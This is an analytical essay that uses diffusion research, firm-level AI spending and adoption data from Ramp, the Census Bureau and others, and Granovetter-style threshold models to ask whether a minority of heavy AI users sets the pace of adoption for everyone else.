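# Does a small minority of eager adopters set the pace of AI deployment for everyone?

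## What it means for a minority to set the pace

Diffusion research is the study of how new products, ideas and practices spread through a population. Rural sociologists in the American Midwest produced its best-known early study in the 1940s. Economists and marketing scholars later joined the field, which has covered the spread of seed corn, prescription drugs, diesel locomotives and machine tools. In nearly every case, people adopt the innovation at very different dates, and a small group goes first.

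Artificial intelligence is spreading unevenly. Some people and firms run AI systems for much of the working day and spend heavily on them, many more use them now and then, and others do not use them at all. The eager minority are those who adopt early and heavily without waiting for others. They may be causing everyone else to adopt faster, or they may just be the first to adopt, and everyone else would have followed at the same speed without them.

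### The S-curve and its categories

The early study concerned hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred parent lines and which outyields the open-pollinated corn that farmers used before. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, the sociologist Bryce Ryan sent a research assistant, Neal Gross, to interview 300 farmers in the Iowa communities of Scranton and Grand Junction about how they had come to plant it. Ryan and Gross published their findings in 1943. In a later bulletin, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, they wrote that the seed left the experimental stage around 1927 and that practically every Iowa farmer was using it a little over ten years later. Some had started ten years or more before others.

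The share of farmers using the seed followed a stretched S-shaped curve over time. It was nearly flat for some years, then rose steeply, then flattened again as the last farmers adopted the seed. *The Diffusion Process* (Bohlen and Beal, 1957) found the same or a similar curve for most of the farm and household practices in 35 American studies. It sorted people by date of adoption into innovators, early adopters, early majority, majority and nonadopters.

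Everett Rogers, another rural sociologist, popularized a version of this scheme in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. He treated adoption dates as a bell curve and divided it at fixed distances from the average date. The first 2.5 percent of adopters are innovators, the next 13.5 percent early adopters, the next 34 percent the early majority, the next 34 percent the late majority, and the last 16 percent laggards. These categories depend only on adoption dates, so every completed diffusion has a first 2.5 percent, even if each person decided independently.

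The economist Zvi Griliches was less interested in which farmer went first than in why whole regions differed. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted the same type of curve, the logistic, to each state and crop district:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here P is the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in year t, and K is the ceiling where that share levels off. The slope b measures the speed of adoption, and a sets the starting date. Griliches explained in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), a summary for scientists in other fields, that a slope of 1.00 means the hybrid share climbed from 12 to 88 percent in four years, and a slope of 0.5 means it took eight.

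### Timing, final level, product and terms

"Pace" most naturally means timing, and the corn belt adopted hybrid corn much earlier than the South. Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois had a tenth of their corn acreage under hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. A hybrid suits only a particular growing season and locality, and breeders produced few good ones for the South until the mid-1940s, so the delay need not reflect conservatism among southern farmers. Seed companies had gone first to the districts where they expected the largest profits, which were those with the most corn. The density of the local market and the date of the companies' arrival had a rank correlation of 0.7, or 0.9 with the Southeast left out.

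Once good hybrid seed was on sale, how fast farmers adopted it depended mostly on profit. Hybrids yielded some 15 to 20 percent more than the old varieties almost everywhere. That is 7.5 to 10 extra bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 3 or 4 on land that yields 20. Griliches found that farmers on the high-yielding land switched faster.

A minority could also affect how many people eventually adopt. In most of the Corn Belt, the share of hybrid corn levelled off near 100 percent, but in the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota it stopped between 30 and 60 percent because many farmers on poor land stood to lose by switching.

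Early adopters can also affect what kind of product everyone else gets. Corn breeders worked for the Corn Belt first, so regions that resembled it could use the same lines. Many of these lines did well in the Southwest, but the Southeast, which had worse trouble with insects and disease, had to wait for seed of its own. Similarly, if an AI company designs its product around its heaviest users, later adopters with similar needs can use it too, while those with different needs may have to wait for one that suits them.

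Adopters also have to accept the terms that come with a technology. Farmers could not reproduce hybrid seed themselves, as Open Textbooks for Hong Kong (2016) notes, so they had to buy it, and it was expensive during the Depression. In many farming communities, men earned standing as good judges of seed corn, and Bohlen and Beal observed that those who switched to hybrids lost it. With AI, the terms include the price, the data a user hands over and whether an employee may decline to use it.

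A keen minority can affect one of these four without affecting the others. It might bring a technology forward by two years without changing the final number of users, or greatly change what the product looks like without affecting any dates.

The adoption rate is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, while intensity of use is how much each adopter uses or spends. Most corn farmers first tried the new seed on a small plot, six acres on average, and almost none planted their whole crop with it the first time. An acreage curve like Griliches's therefore reflects both farmers starting to use the seed and farmers planting more of it. Total use is the number of people or firms multiplied by the adoption rate and by average intensity, so very different situations can produce the same total. If ten firms out of a hundred spend $100,000 each on AI, the total is $1 million, the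 same as if all hundred spent $10,000 each. If those ten firms spend more, the adoption rate doesn't change, and whether their spending affects the other ninety is a separate question.

### Being first and being followed

The corn studies give reason not to infer influence from adoption dates. Bohlen and Beal estimated that a community would have only two or three innovators, people with large farms, money to risk and contacts well beyond the county. Other farmers watched them but seldom named them as sources of information. They disproportionately named members of the early majority, who were only slightly different from their neighbours and could not risk being wrong very often. Interviews may miss some of the innovators' influence, because a farmer who copies what he sees over a fence may not think of the man who planted it as a source. Still, these findings give some reason to doubt that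 the very first adopters lead the rest directly.

The S-curve does not settle the matter either, because two quite different processes produce it. One is contagion. Karshenas and Stoneman, in *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects*, set it out as follows. Suppose S people out of N have adopted, and the others adopt after contact with somebody who has. New adoptions per year are then

θ × (S/N) × (N − S)

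where θ is the rate at which contact turns into adoption. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to meet, and slow at the end because there are few people left to persuade. Solving the equation gives Griliches's logistic curve, with θ as the slope.

Adoption can follow an S-curve even if people have no influence on one another. Each person has a reservation price, the most they would pay, and buys when the market price falls to it. Karshenas and Stoneman call this a rank effect, since buyers differ in how much they stand to gain. Peyton Young calls it a moving equilibrium in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (2006). Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, credits Paul David with showing, in a long-unpublished 1969 paper, how differences among adopters produce S-shaped paths. If reservation prices follow a logistic bell curve with spread s, and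 the price falls by a constant amount c each year, the adoption rate follows the same logistic formula as adoption through contact, with a slope of c/s. The curve is steeper when the price falls faster or buyers are more alike.

Changing the number of early adopters has different effects under contagion and under falling prices. Suppose adoption follows a curve with a slope of 1.00 and has reached 5 percent of people by a certain date. If only 0.5 percent had adopted by then, contagion would delay all later adopters by about 2.3 years. Under falling prices, the remaining 95 percent would buy on the same days as before.

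Aggregate adoption figures are rarely enough to choose between these accounts. Kandler and Steele compared a social-learning model with one in which people have different thresholds for adopting, and showed that the usual pattern of adoption over time may fit either. (In another family of models, a person's threshold is the share of others who must adopt first.) Griliches (1998), in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*, expressed some discomfort with his decision to let time drive the corn adoption curve, and recalled trying an alternative in a thesis appendix, where better seed and falling prices drove adoption.

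Data on individual firms are more informative than totals. When Karshenas and Stoneman studied computer-controlled machine tools in British engineering, they found strong evidence both for rank effects and for learning that grows as a technology spreads, so both processes seem to have been at work at once. They found little evidence for effects that work through competitors' profits. The learning result is weaker than the rank result because they measured learning as the change over time in a firm's chance of adopting, after allowing for the factors they could measure. An unmeasured influence that grew steadily would look much the same.

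Even if most people adopt a technology because its price falls, the eager minority may still play a role. Stokey (2021) points out that as a technology improves and becomes cheaper to adopt, early adoption by some users makes later adoption easier for a broader set. If the first buyers' money pays for the improvements, they have brought in later adopters without any direct contact.

### The vanishing-minority test

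One way to test a claim that a minority sets the pace is to ask whether, without that minority, everyone else would adopt the technology later, end up using it less, or get a different product or different terms. The comparison should assume that the early, heavy users never adopt the technology, and that suppliers, prices and everyone else can respond. Holding prices fixed would exclude any effect that the minority's spending has on others through prices. Removing the minority may also make little difference because the next most eager people take its place.

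Nobody can run this test on a whole society, but Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker, two management scholars at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came closer than most with an experiment in the autumn of 2014. A student club offered every MIT undergraduate $100 in Bitcoin, and 3,108 signed up. Catalini and Tucker's paper, *Seeding the S-Curve* (2016), classed the first quarter to sign up as natural early adopters. These students were more likely than the rest to be top programmers or to have released an app. A random half of all participants received their Bitcoin two weeks late. Because everyone was given Bitcoin, the researchers measured rejection by who converted it to dollars within two weeks of being paid.

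The delay raised the share of natural early adopters who cashed out from 10.8 to 18.3 percent, but it made no difference among ordinary students, about 10 percent of whom cashed out either way. The effect was concentrated in dormitories, where students could see who had been paid, with little sign of it off campus. The delay also seems to have affected other people. According to MIT News' *Bitcoin study*, dormitories with an above-median share of delayed early adopters had 45 percent fewer active Bitcoin users after 225 days.

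That is a large gap, and the randomised delay makes it better evidence than any S-curve. It falls short of the vanishing test because the delayed enthusiasts still lived down the corridor and had visibly given up on Bitcoin, which may well have put neighbours off more than their absence would have. Bitcoin was also a free gift with few immediate uses, so other people's opinions of it probably mattered more than they would for a tool whose value a user can check in an afternoon.

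There are three competing views of who sets the pace of AI deployment. The first is that a small minority of eager adopters does, because their spending, their example and the pressure they put on competitors and colleagues lead others to adopt. The second is that suppliers do, because they decide what to build, whom to sell it to and what to switch on by default, much as seed companies decided when Alabama would get hybrid corn. The third is that the slowest institutions do, because a hospital, school or bank cannot deploy a system until its regulators, insurers and own procedures allow it, however keen some of its staff may be.

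## How much AI use and spending comes from the heaviest users

The argument that an eager minority sets the pace usually starts with spending. If a few customers provide most of their revenue, AI companies will plan budgets, products and prices around those customers, and this will affect everyone else.

### Two groups of heavy spenders

Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and bill payment to businesses, publishes a monthly index of its customers' AI spending. It ranks the firms that paid for AI in a given month by how much they spent on it per employee. In June 2026, the top 1 percent spent $7,449 per employee, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* The top 10 percent spent $611, and the median firm spent $11.38, about the price of one seat on a business subscription to ChatGPT or Claude. Even the top 1 percent spent less per employee than half of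 a software engineer's typical monthly salary.

Ramp (2026) reports the median within each top group, so the $7,449 figure for the top 1 percent is the bill of a firm that outspends 99.5 percent of paying firms. By September the index covered more than 85,000 firms, and 55.9 percent of them paid for AI, so the top 1 percent was about 475 firms.

Ramp's best-known figure concerns a different top 1 percent, ranked by total bill rather than spending per employee. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) that 1 percent of business customers bring in 80 percent of the revenue of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A start-up with ten employees that spends $7,449 a month on each pays about $75,000. A bank with 50,000 employees that spends $50 on each pays $2.5 million, yet it would be nowhere near the top of the per-employee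 ranking.

If 1 percent of customers bring in 80 percent of the revenue, the average customer in that group pays about 400 times as much as the average customer outside it. A 25 percent rise in the top group's spending would then add as much revenue as all the other customers doubling theirs.

Ramp's clients are not a random sample of American business, but Anthropic has also published figures on its own customers. Sacra, which researches private companies, took them from the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. In the year to September 2026, about 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of its revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers paid the rest, an average of about $19 a month each.

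The concentration may also be growing. *AI交易裂缝扩大*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, cites an estimate by the data firm YipitData that Anthropic's top 1 percent of customers provided 46 percent of its revenue in August 2026, up from 25 percent a year earlier. The 46 percent figure is well below Ramp's 80 percent, but YipitData and Ramp observe different customers, which may explain much of the gap.

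Some of the biggest customers may be companies that resell AI to many smaller ones. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), which cites Reuters' account of the prospectus. Investors have guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding assistants that resell access to AI models to large numbers of programmers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* states this guess as fact. If the guess is right, part of the concentration arises because many people's use is billed to one customer. Anthropic has since become less dependent on any one buyer. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10 percent of its revenue, though the five largest together supplied about a quarter.

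### How many firms and workers use AI at all

Spending per employee measures intensity of use. The adoption rate is much less lopsided, but researchers disagree widely about what it is.

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and its article *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the results for December 2025 to May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, draws on a longer questionnaire from the same winter. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census survey with the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions workers, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions senior executives. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) also analysed the survey of executives. Gallup polls employees and published its latest results in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees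 Spend Time at Work* (November 2026).

| Who counted | What they counted | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that used AI in any business function | Dec 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Ramp | Firms on Ramp that paid for AI that month | Sept 2026 | 55.9% |
| Allen, from the workers' survey | Workers who use generative AI at work | Nov 2025 | 41% |
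| Allen, from the executives' survey | Workers whose employer uses any AI | Nov 2025 | 78% |
| Allen, from the executives' survey | Workers whose employer uses language models | Nov 2025 | 54% |
| Gallup | Employees who use AI at work daily | July to Sept 2026 | 16% |

Much of the spread in adoption estimates comes from counting firms in some surveys and people in others. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27 percent of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of firms and employ 56 percent of workers. They are also more likely to use AI, with 37 percent telling the Census Bureau that they used it, compared with fewer than 20 percent of firms with four or fewer employees. If nine firms with 10 employees each do not use AI and one firm with 910 employees does, the adoption rate is 10 percent of firms, or 91 percent when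 weighted by employment.

Weighting by employment has its own drawback, because it counts everyone at a firm that uses AI anywhere. Allen treats the executives' 78 percent as an upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools. Many of those workers do not use the tools, and some of the executives use them little. The most common answer to the survey question about frequency, given by 35 percent of respondents, was up to one hour a week.

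Survey wording also affects reported adoption rates. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", which excludes uses such as drafting emails. It then asked about use in any business function. The reported rate in manufacturing more than doubled between the old series and the new, rising by 7.5 percentage points. Businesses that have answered the Census survey before may still count only substantial uses of AI, while executives may feel some pressure to report that their company uses it.

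Ramp counts payments, so it misses free tools and employees who use personal accounts. But firms that run their spending through a service like Ramp's are probably quicker than most to buy software, which would inflate its figure. The consultancy McKinsey reports an even higher figure, with nearly nine in ten survey respondents saying their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36 percent of those respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

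These numbers go out of date quickly. Fortune reported in December 2026, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, that the Census figure had reached a quarter of businesses. Gallup's share of daily users has doubled since mid-2025, when it was 8 percent.

One employee in six uses AI every day, a far larger group than the firms at the top of Ramp's rankings. Most of the firms these employees work for use AI narrowly, since 57 percent of the firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI had put it into three or fewer business functions. The eager minority could therefore mean tens of millions of people who use a chatbot daily or a few hundred firms that spend thousands of dollars per employee, and the argument about spending depends on the firms.

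### Growth inside firms that already use AI

AI companies mostly measure use in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records to study ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that organisations buy and manage for their staff. Three of the five researchers work at OpenAI, and OpenAI paid the other two as contractors. The paper reports that the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that had adopted it by June 2025.

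With June 2025 output set at 1, total output reached 7 by March. Output from firms that were already customers in June rose from 1 to almost 4, so their increased use accounted for about half of the growth, and new customers accounted for the rest.

Use accelerated in early 2026 among old and new customers alike. If the growth had come only from firms learning to use the tool, those that bought it in 2024 should have accelerated well before those that bought it in late 2025. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that something affected customers broadly, but they do not identify it. An improvement in the product is an obvious candidate, and that would mean the supplier set the pace for all of these firms at once.

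Their comparison of public companies also helps explain why the two top 1 percent groups differ. The median company that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for companies that had not, and about eleven times the revenue. But among adopters, larger companies used it less per employee. A large company can therefore be one of OpenAI's biggest customers while its typical employee hardly uses the product.

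Use is spread widely inside these firms. Engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11 percent of weekly users at the average firm. Trainees and others early in their careers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at their firm, and executives sent fewer. But the study leaves out the API, which lets a company's own software call a model, and only a small part of the output it measured came from coding agents, which write and run programs over many steps. A large part of the heaviest spending goes to the API and coding agents. In Ramp's October data, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department.

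### What the money pays for

Heavy users' spending could affect everyone else because it pays for better models, influences what companies build, and may lower prices.

The evidence for the first step has become much stronger in a year. In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Customers covered little more than a third of its operating costs, and investors covered the rest. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Customers covered about 97 percent of operating costs that quarter, and most of that money came from the 11,900 large accounts. Anthropic has also signed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which it could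 hardly have done on the revenue from 40 million customers who pay $19 a month.

Fortune (2026) described companies putting roughly 2 percent of GDP a year into AI on the premise that demand for computing is close to infinite. The heaviest users are the main evidence for that premise, since the median firm spends only $11 a month. If those users cut back, data centre construction would probably slow well before the median firm changed its habits.

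Some of the money that heavy users spend, though, came from investors. Ramp found that start-ups with venture capital spend $76 per employee per month on AI, more than ten times as much as companies owned by private equity funds. 许 describes one example. The investment firm Coatue put money into Cursor's parent company, Cursor bought Claude tokens, and those purchases counted as revenue for Anthropic, in which Coatue also holds shares. If Cursor had never existed, Coatue might have given more money to Anthropic directly. This weakens the claim that heavy users are indispensable, because part of what they spend is money that investors already wanted to put into AI.

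Their commitment is also weak. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stressed that Anthropic's obligations are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. If all of these customers left, Anthropic would lose about three-quarters of its revenue. Google and Meta would carry on because their advertising businesses can pay for their models. Other users would probably still get good AI, but later and from a different mix of companies.

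The standard theory of the second step, the steering of products, comes from Eric von Hippel, a management scholar at MIT. *Lead Users* (1986) defines lead users by two characteristics. They have needs that most of a market will share months or years later, and they stand to gain a great deal from a solution, so they often build one themselves before any manufacturer offers it. A manufacturer that studies them can learn early what its ordinary customers will want. As with seed bred for the Corn Belt, products designed for the heaviest AI users will suit everybody else only if those users' needs turn out to be general.

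AI companies seem to follow the heavy spenders. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reported from Ramp's data that by March 2026 Anthropic was taking more than 73 percent of what companies spent when buying AI tools for the first time, up from about half ten weeks earlier. The Wall Street Journal had just reported that OpenAI was considering shifting its focus from consumer products, such as video generators, browsers and devices, to business customers. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic's success, although it may have had other reasons.

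Some evidence supports treating programmers as lead users. Kharazian describes how Anthropic started with a coding agent and then released an agent for a wider public, and how SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has since done the same. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3 percent. A product that programmers paid for seems to have become the basis of one for people who do not program.

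Customer service's share of the spending that Ramp could classify by department rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, making it the most important new use outside engineering. Kharazian expects these teams to prefer fast, cheap models to the most capable and expensive ones. The uses that firms most often reported to the Census Bureau were sales and marketing (52 percent of users), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). A sales team may benefit from a model trained to work through a large codebase, but programmers' demands are a poor guide to what the team needs most.

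Heavy use can also make the product worse for other people, at least temporarily. In spring 2026 Anthropic's service deteriorated because the company was short of computing capacity, according to *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. When capacity is fixed, whatever a coding agent uses is unavailable to other users. Heavy users' spending eventually pays for more capacity, but their demand rises before that capacity is available.

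### Whether heavy users lower prices

Epoch AI research, summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, found that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any other transformative technology. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, businesses paid an average of $0.68 per million tokens in September, 41 percent below the March peak of $1.15. Kharazian reported a further 21 percent fall over the next month or so.

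An average price of this kind can fall because suppliers cut their prices or because customers switch to cheaper models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced price cuts, and some firms made cheaper models the default for all their staff. In Ramp's data, the most advanced models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53 percent in August to 45 percent in September.

Heavy users may have helped to bring prices down. Their money paid for research and larger data centres, which reduce the cost of producing a token. This is plausible, but nobody in these sources has measured how much of the fall in prices it explains. Heavy users also shop around. Ramp found that the top 1 percent of spenders buy from several AI suppliers at once, and a customer with a large bill and no contract can credibly threaten to leave. Small customers who never compared suppliers also pay less if the supplier responds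 by lowering its published price, but not if it offers a private discount.

Competition from cheap models was probably at least as important. 许 reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two of its models by up to 80 percent in late July, within three days of the Chinese company Moonshot releasing Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anybody can download and run. Few American businesses had switched to such models, and Ramp estimated that at most 6.4 percent of the firms that spend on AI used them. The heaviest users were the most likely to switch, and Kharazian, in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, wondered whether cheap models would remain limited to the most AI-intensive firms. So a small group of demanding buyers may have made Moonshot's release a real threat to OpenAI, though OpenAI might well have cut its prices anyway.

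AI spending by the top 1 percent probably did not fall in August, although Ramp reported in September that it had dropped 9.7 percent, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee. Several news outlets and investors took the wider slowdown in Ramp's data as a sign that the boom was weakening. Ramp itself warned that August is a holiday month, that estimates for such a small group are volatile, and that late transactions could change the figure. Late transactions did change it, and Ramp's index now gives $8,568 for August, 7 percent above the July figure it first reported. July's figure may have changed since as well, so it is hard to say how much spending rose.

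The slowdown in total spending on tokens is better established. Spending hardly grew in August and September, 许 reports, while the number of tokens went on rising. The relation between the two is simple:

spending = tokens used × average price per token

In the four weeks to 23 October, businesses that use Ramp's tool for tracking token costs bought 37 percent more tokens and spent 9 percent more money, so the average price per token fell by about 21 percent. When prices fall, suppliers earn more only if use grows enough to more than offset the drop. It did in those four weeks, but in August and September the two roughly cancelled out. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, concluded that unlimited demand for computing may exist only when computing is almost free.

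Heavy users also have budgets. The ride-hailing company Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget on Claude by May. A company that overspends like this could raise its budget or limit its staff's use, and the defaults that Ramp heard about suggest that many firms chose a mild limit. When heavy users economize, suppliers have a reason to build cheap, efficient models that suit ordinary firms, but there is less money for the expensive models that come before them. Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, expected the cheaper models to threaten the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses.

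### Is the median firm becoming more like the top 1 percent?

Investors watch Ramp's figures partly because they hope everyone else will eventually spend like today's heaviest spenders. Both groups spent more in the autumn than in June.

| 2026 | Top 1 percent | Top 10 percent | Median firm | Top 1 percent as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | $7,449 | $611 | $11.38 | 655 |
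| August | $8,568 | $740 | $14.74 | 581 |
| September | $9,568 | $813 | $15.70 | 609 |
| October | $10,200 | $801 | $16.32 | 625 |

Between June and October, spending per employee rose by 43 percent at the median firm and 37 percent in the top 1 percent, so the median firm caught up slightly in proportion. But the gap in dollars grew, with the median firm adding $4.94 per employee and the top 1 percent about $2,750. Since August the gap has widened again in proportion too. The June figures are the least comparable, because Ramp has revised the later months as more transactions came in.

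At the June-to-October rate, the median firm would need almost six years to reach what the top 1 percent were spending in June. At the slower rate since August, it would need ten. These figures illustrate the size of the gap and are not forecasts. Newly paying firms tend to start with small bills, which lowers the median, so firms that have been paying for a year have probably increased their spending faster than the table suggests.

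Part of the gap in spending comes from how the two groups buy AI. A median firm that pays by the seat has a fixed monthly bill, so when models get better or cheaper, it gets a more useful product at the same price. A firm that pays by the token could buy about 70 percent more tokens per dollar in September than in March. Use at ordinary firms could therefore grow a good deal with little change in their spending, and Ramp's figures would hardly show it.

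Sectors are converging more clearly in the share of firms that pay for AI than in how much those firms spend. In September, the share of businesses paying for AI rose by 1.9 percentage points in construction, to 43.2 percent, and by 1.6 points in retail, to 49.9 percent. In the information sector, which includes software companies, it fell by 0.1 points, to 79.9 percent. Kharazian finds little sign that firms in the slower sectors go on to spend heavily once they start paying. He describes the biggest customers as mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and says that growth in the median and top 10 percent groups is relatively slow.

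Those companies employ a lot of programmers, whose work suits coding agents unusually well, and a building firm or a chain of shops cannot copy them just by raising its budget. AI use also still depends on people. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card purchases. If agents were working around the clock without supervision, the weekend share should have risen. For now, a firm that wants to use AI as heavily as the top 1 percent needs employees with suitable work to hand over and time to supervise it. It also needs a reason to spend the money, and Slok sees no sign yet, at scale, of higher revenue or lower costs that would justify the spending.

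## When a few early adopters can bring in everyone else

Heavy users' spending affects other people indirectly, through what suppliers build and how much they charge. Early adopters may also affect others more directly, because some people and firms wait until enough others have adopted AI. A law firm may wait until several of its rivals use it, and a teacher may wait until most colleagues do. How many people a small, eager group can bring in then depends on how many adopters each person or firm is waiting for.

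### Granovetter's crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) modeled what happens when people have different thresholds, meaning the share of others who must adopt before they will. He treated a threshold as the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs, so two people can have the same threshold for different reasons. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to also cover strikes, voting and the spread of innovations.

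Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, 2 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. Now replace the person with threshold 1 with a second person whose threshold is 2. The same person breaks the window, but nobody joins in. A newspaper would probably report a mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

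The general rule needs only one function. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have adopted by time t. In the next period, adopters are exactly those whose thresholds r(t) has reached:

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

Adoption starts from zero, so the first to adopt are the eager minority, the share F(0) who will adopt even if nobody else has. Adoption then rises until another round adds nobody, which happens at a share r where F(r) = r. Granovetter found this equilibrium by plotting F against r along with the 45-degree line, which marks where the two are equal. Adoption rises as long as the curve is above the line and stops where they first meet.

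Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, show that complete adoption in a group of N people requires more than L people to have a threshold of L or lower, at every level L from 0 to N − 1. If all 100 people in a crowd have a threshold of 1, no one riots, because each person would join after seeing a single rioter but no one will go first. A crowd with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99 is far more reluctant on average, but everyone in it ends up rioting.

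Granovetter's most striking result concerns thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 percent. When the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds are spread, is small, only a handful of people riot. The number rises to about six as the spread grows, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. At that point only about two people have a threshold of zero or below, yet they set off a riot that draws in almost everybody. As the spread widens further, the total falls towards 50 because more and more people have thresholds that are never reached.

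The same bell curve illustrates critical mass, the adoption rate above which further adoption sustains itself. With a standard deviation of 10, the riot stalls below 1 percent of the crowd. But the curve crosses the 45-degree line again at about 14 percent, and above that point every round brings in more people until nearly everyone has joined. This crowd's critical mass is therefore about 14 percent. If some outside event got 15 people rioting at once, nearly everyone else would follow. A subsidy or an employer's order could push adoption of a new technology past its critical mass in the same way.

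Outcomes in this model can also depend on luck. Granovetter imagined a city where 1 percent of people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and drew crowds of 100 from it at random. No instigator is present in 37 percent of crowds, and another 14 percent contain exactly one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of crowds end with one rioter or none, although the city as a whole has the mix of thresholds that makes everybody riot. If AI adoption works this way, two similar towns or trades might end up with very different levels of adoption, and comparing them would not reveal why.

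Macy and Evtushenko doubted that people follow their thresholds so exactly. They gave each person a probability of joining that rises smoothly as participation nears the threshold, so people acted against their threshold about 3 percent of the time on average. This removed most of the unpredictability. Groups without an instigator sometimes started anyway because somebody joined by chance, and these effects grew with the size of the group. One missing person should therefore matter less in a market of thousands of firms than in Granovetter's square. But Macy and Evtushenko agree with him that adoption can still stall well short of what most members want.

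### Two invented industries

Suppose that in one industry 10 percent of firms adopt AI whatever the others do, 50 percent have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and 40 percent never adopt. When a share r of firms has adopted, it has reached the thresholds of that same share of the middle group, so

F(r) = 0.10 + 0.5r

Adoption rises from 10 percent to 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and settles at 20, since 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. This equilibrium is stable because adoption moves back toward 20 percent after a small disturbance. Under the same rule, it falls from 22 percent to 21 and rises from 18 percent to 19.

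The number 0.5 is the response slope, which is how many percentage points adoption rises when others' adoption rises by one point. If 1 percent of firms moved from the group that never adopts to the eager group, they would lead another half a percent to adopt, which would lead another quarter of a percent, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 points. This is the social multiplier, the total rise in adoption divided by the initial rise that set it off. For a constant slope s below one,

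social multiplier = 1 / (1 − s)

If the slope s is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.11, so the eager firms matter little beyond their own adoption. If s is 0.9, the multiplier is 10. How strongly early adopters pull others along therefore depends largely on s, and estimating s for firms requires data on how each firm reacts to its competitors.

Without the eager 10 percent, nobody in this industry would ever adopt, because none of the other firms will go first. By that test, the eager firms are responsible for all of the industry's 20 percent adoption, but the other 80 percent of firms still do not adopt.

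In a second industry, the thresholds of firms outside the eager group are spread evenly between 20 and 100 percent. If the eager group is 19 percent of firms, it reaches no other firm's threshold, and adoption stays at 19 percent. If it is 21 percent, the firms with thresholds between 20 and 21 percent join, which takes adoption to almost 22 percent and brings in the next firms. Each round closes only 1.25 percent of the remaining gap to full adoption, but in the end every firm adopts.

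If firms look around once a month, adoption passes 50 percent after about three years and 90 percent after nearly fourteen. An industry above its critical mass could therefore look stuck for several years, and someone who surveyed it twice in the same year would probably conclude that the eager firms had little influence.

The multiplier in this industry depends on the size of the eager group. Raising that group from 15 to 17 percent adds 2 points of adoption, a multiplier of 1, while raising it from 19 to 21 percent adds 81 points, a multiplier of about 40. Even a careful estimate made at one level of adoption could therefore be badly wrong at the next.

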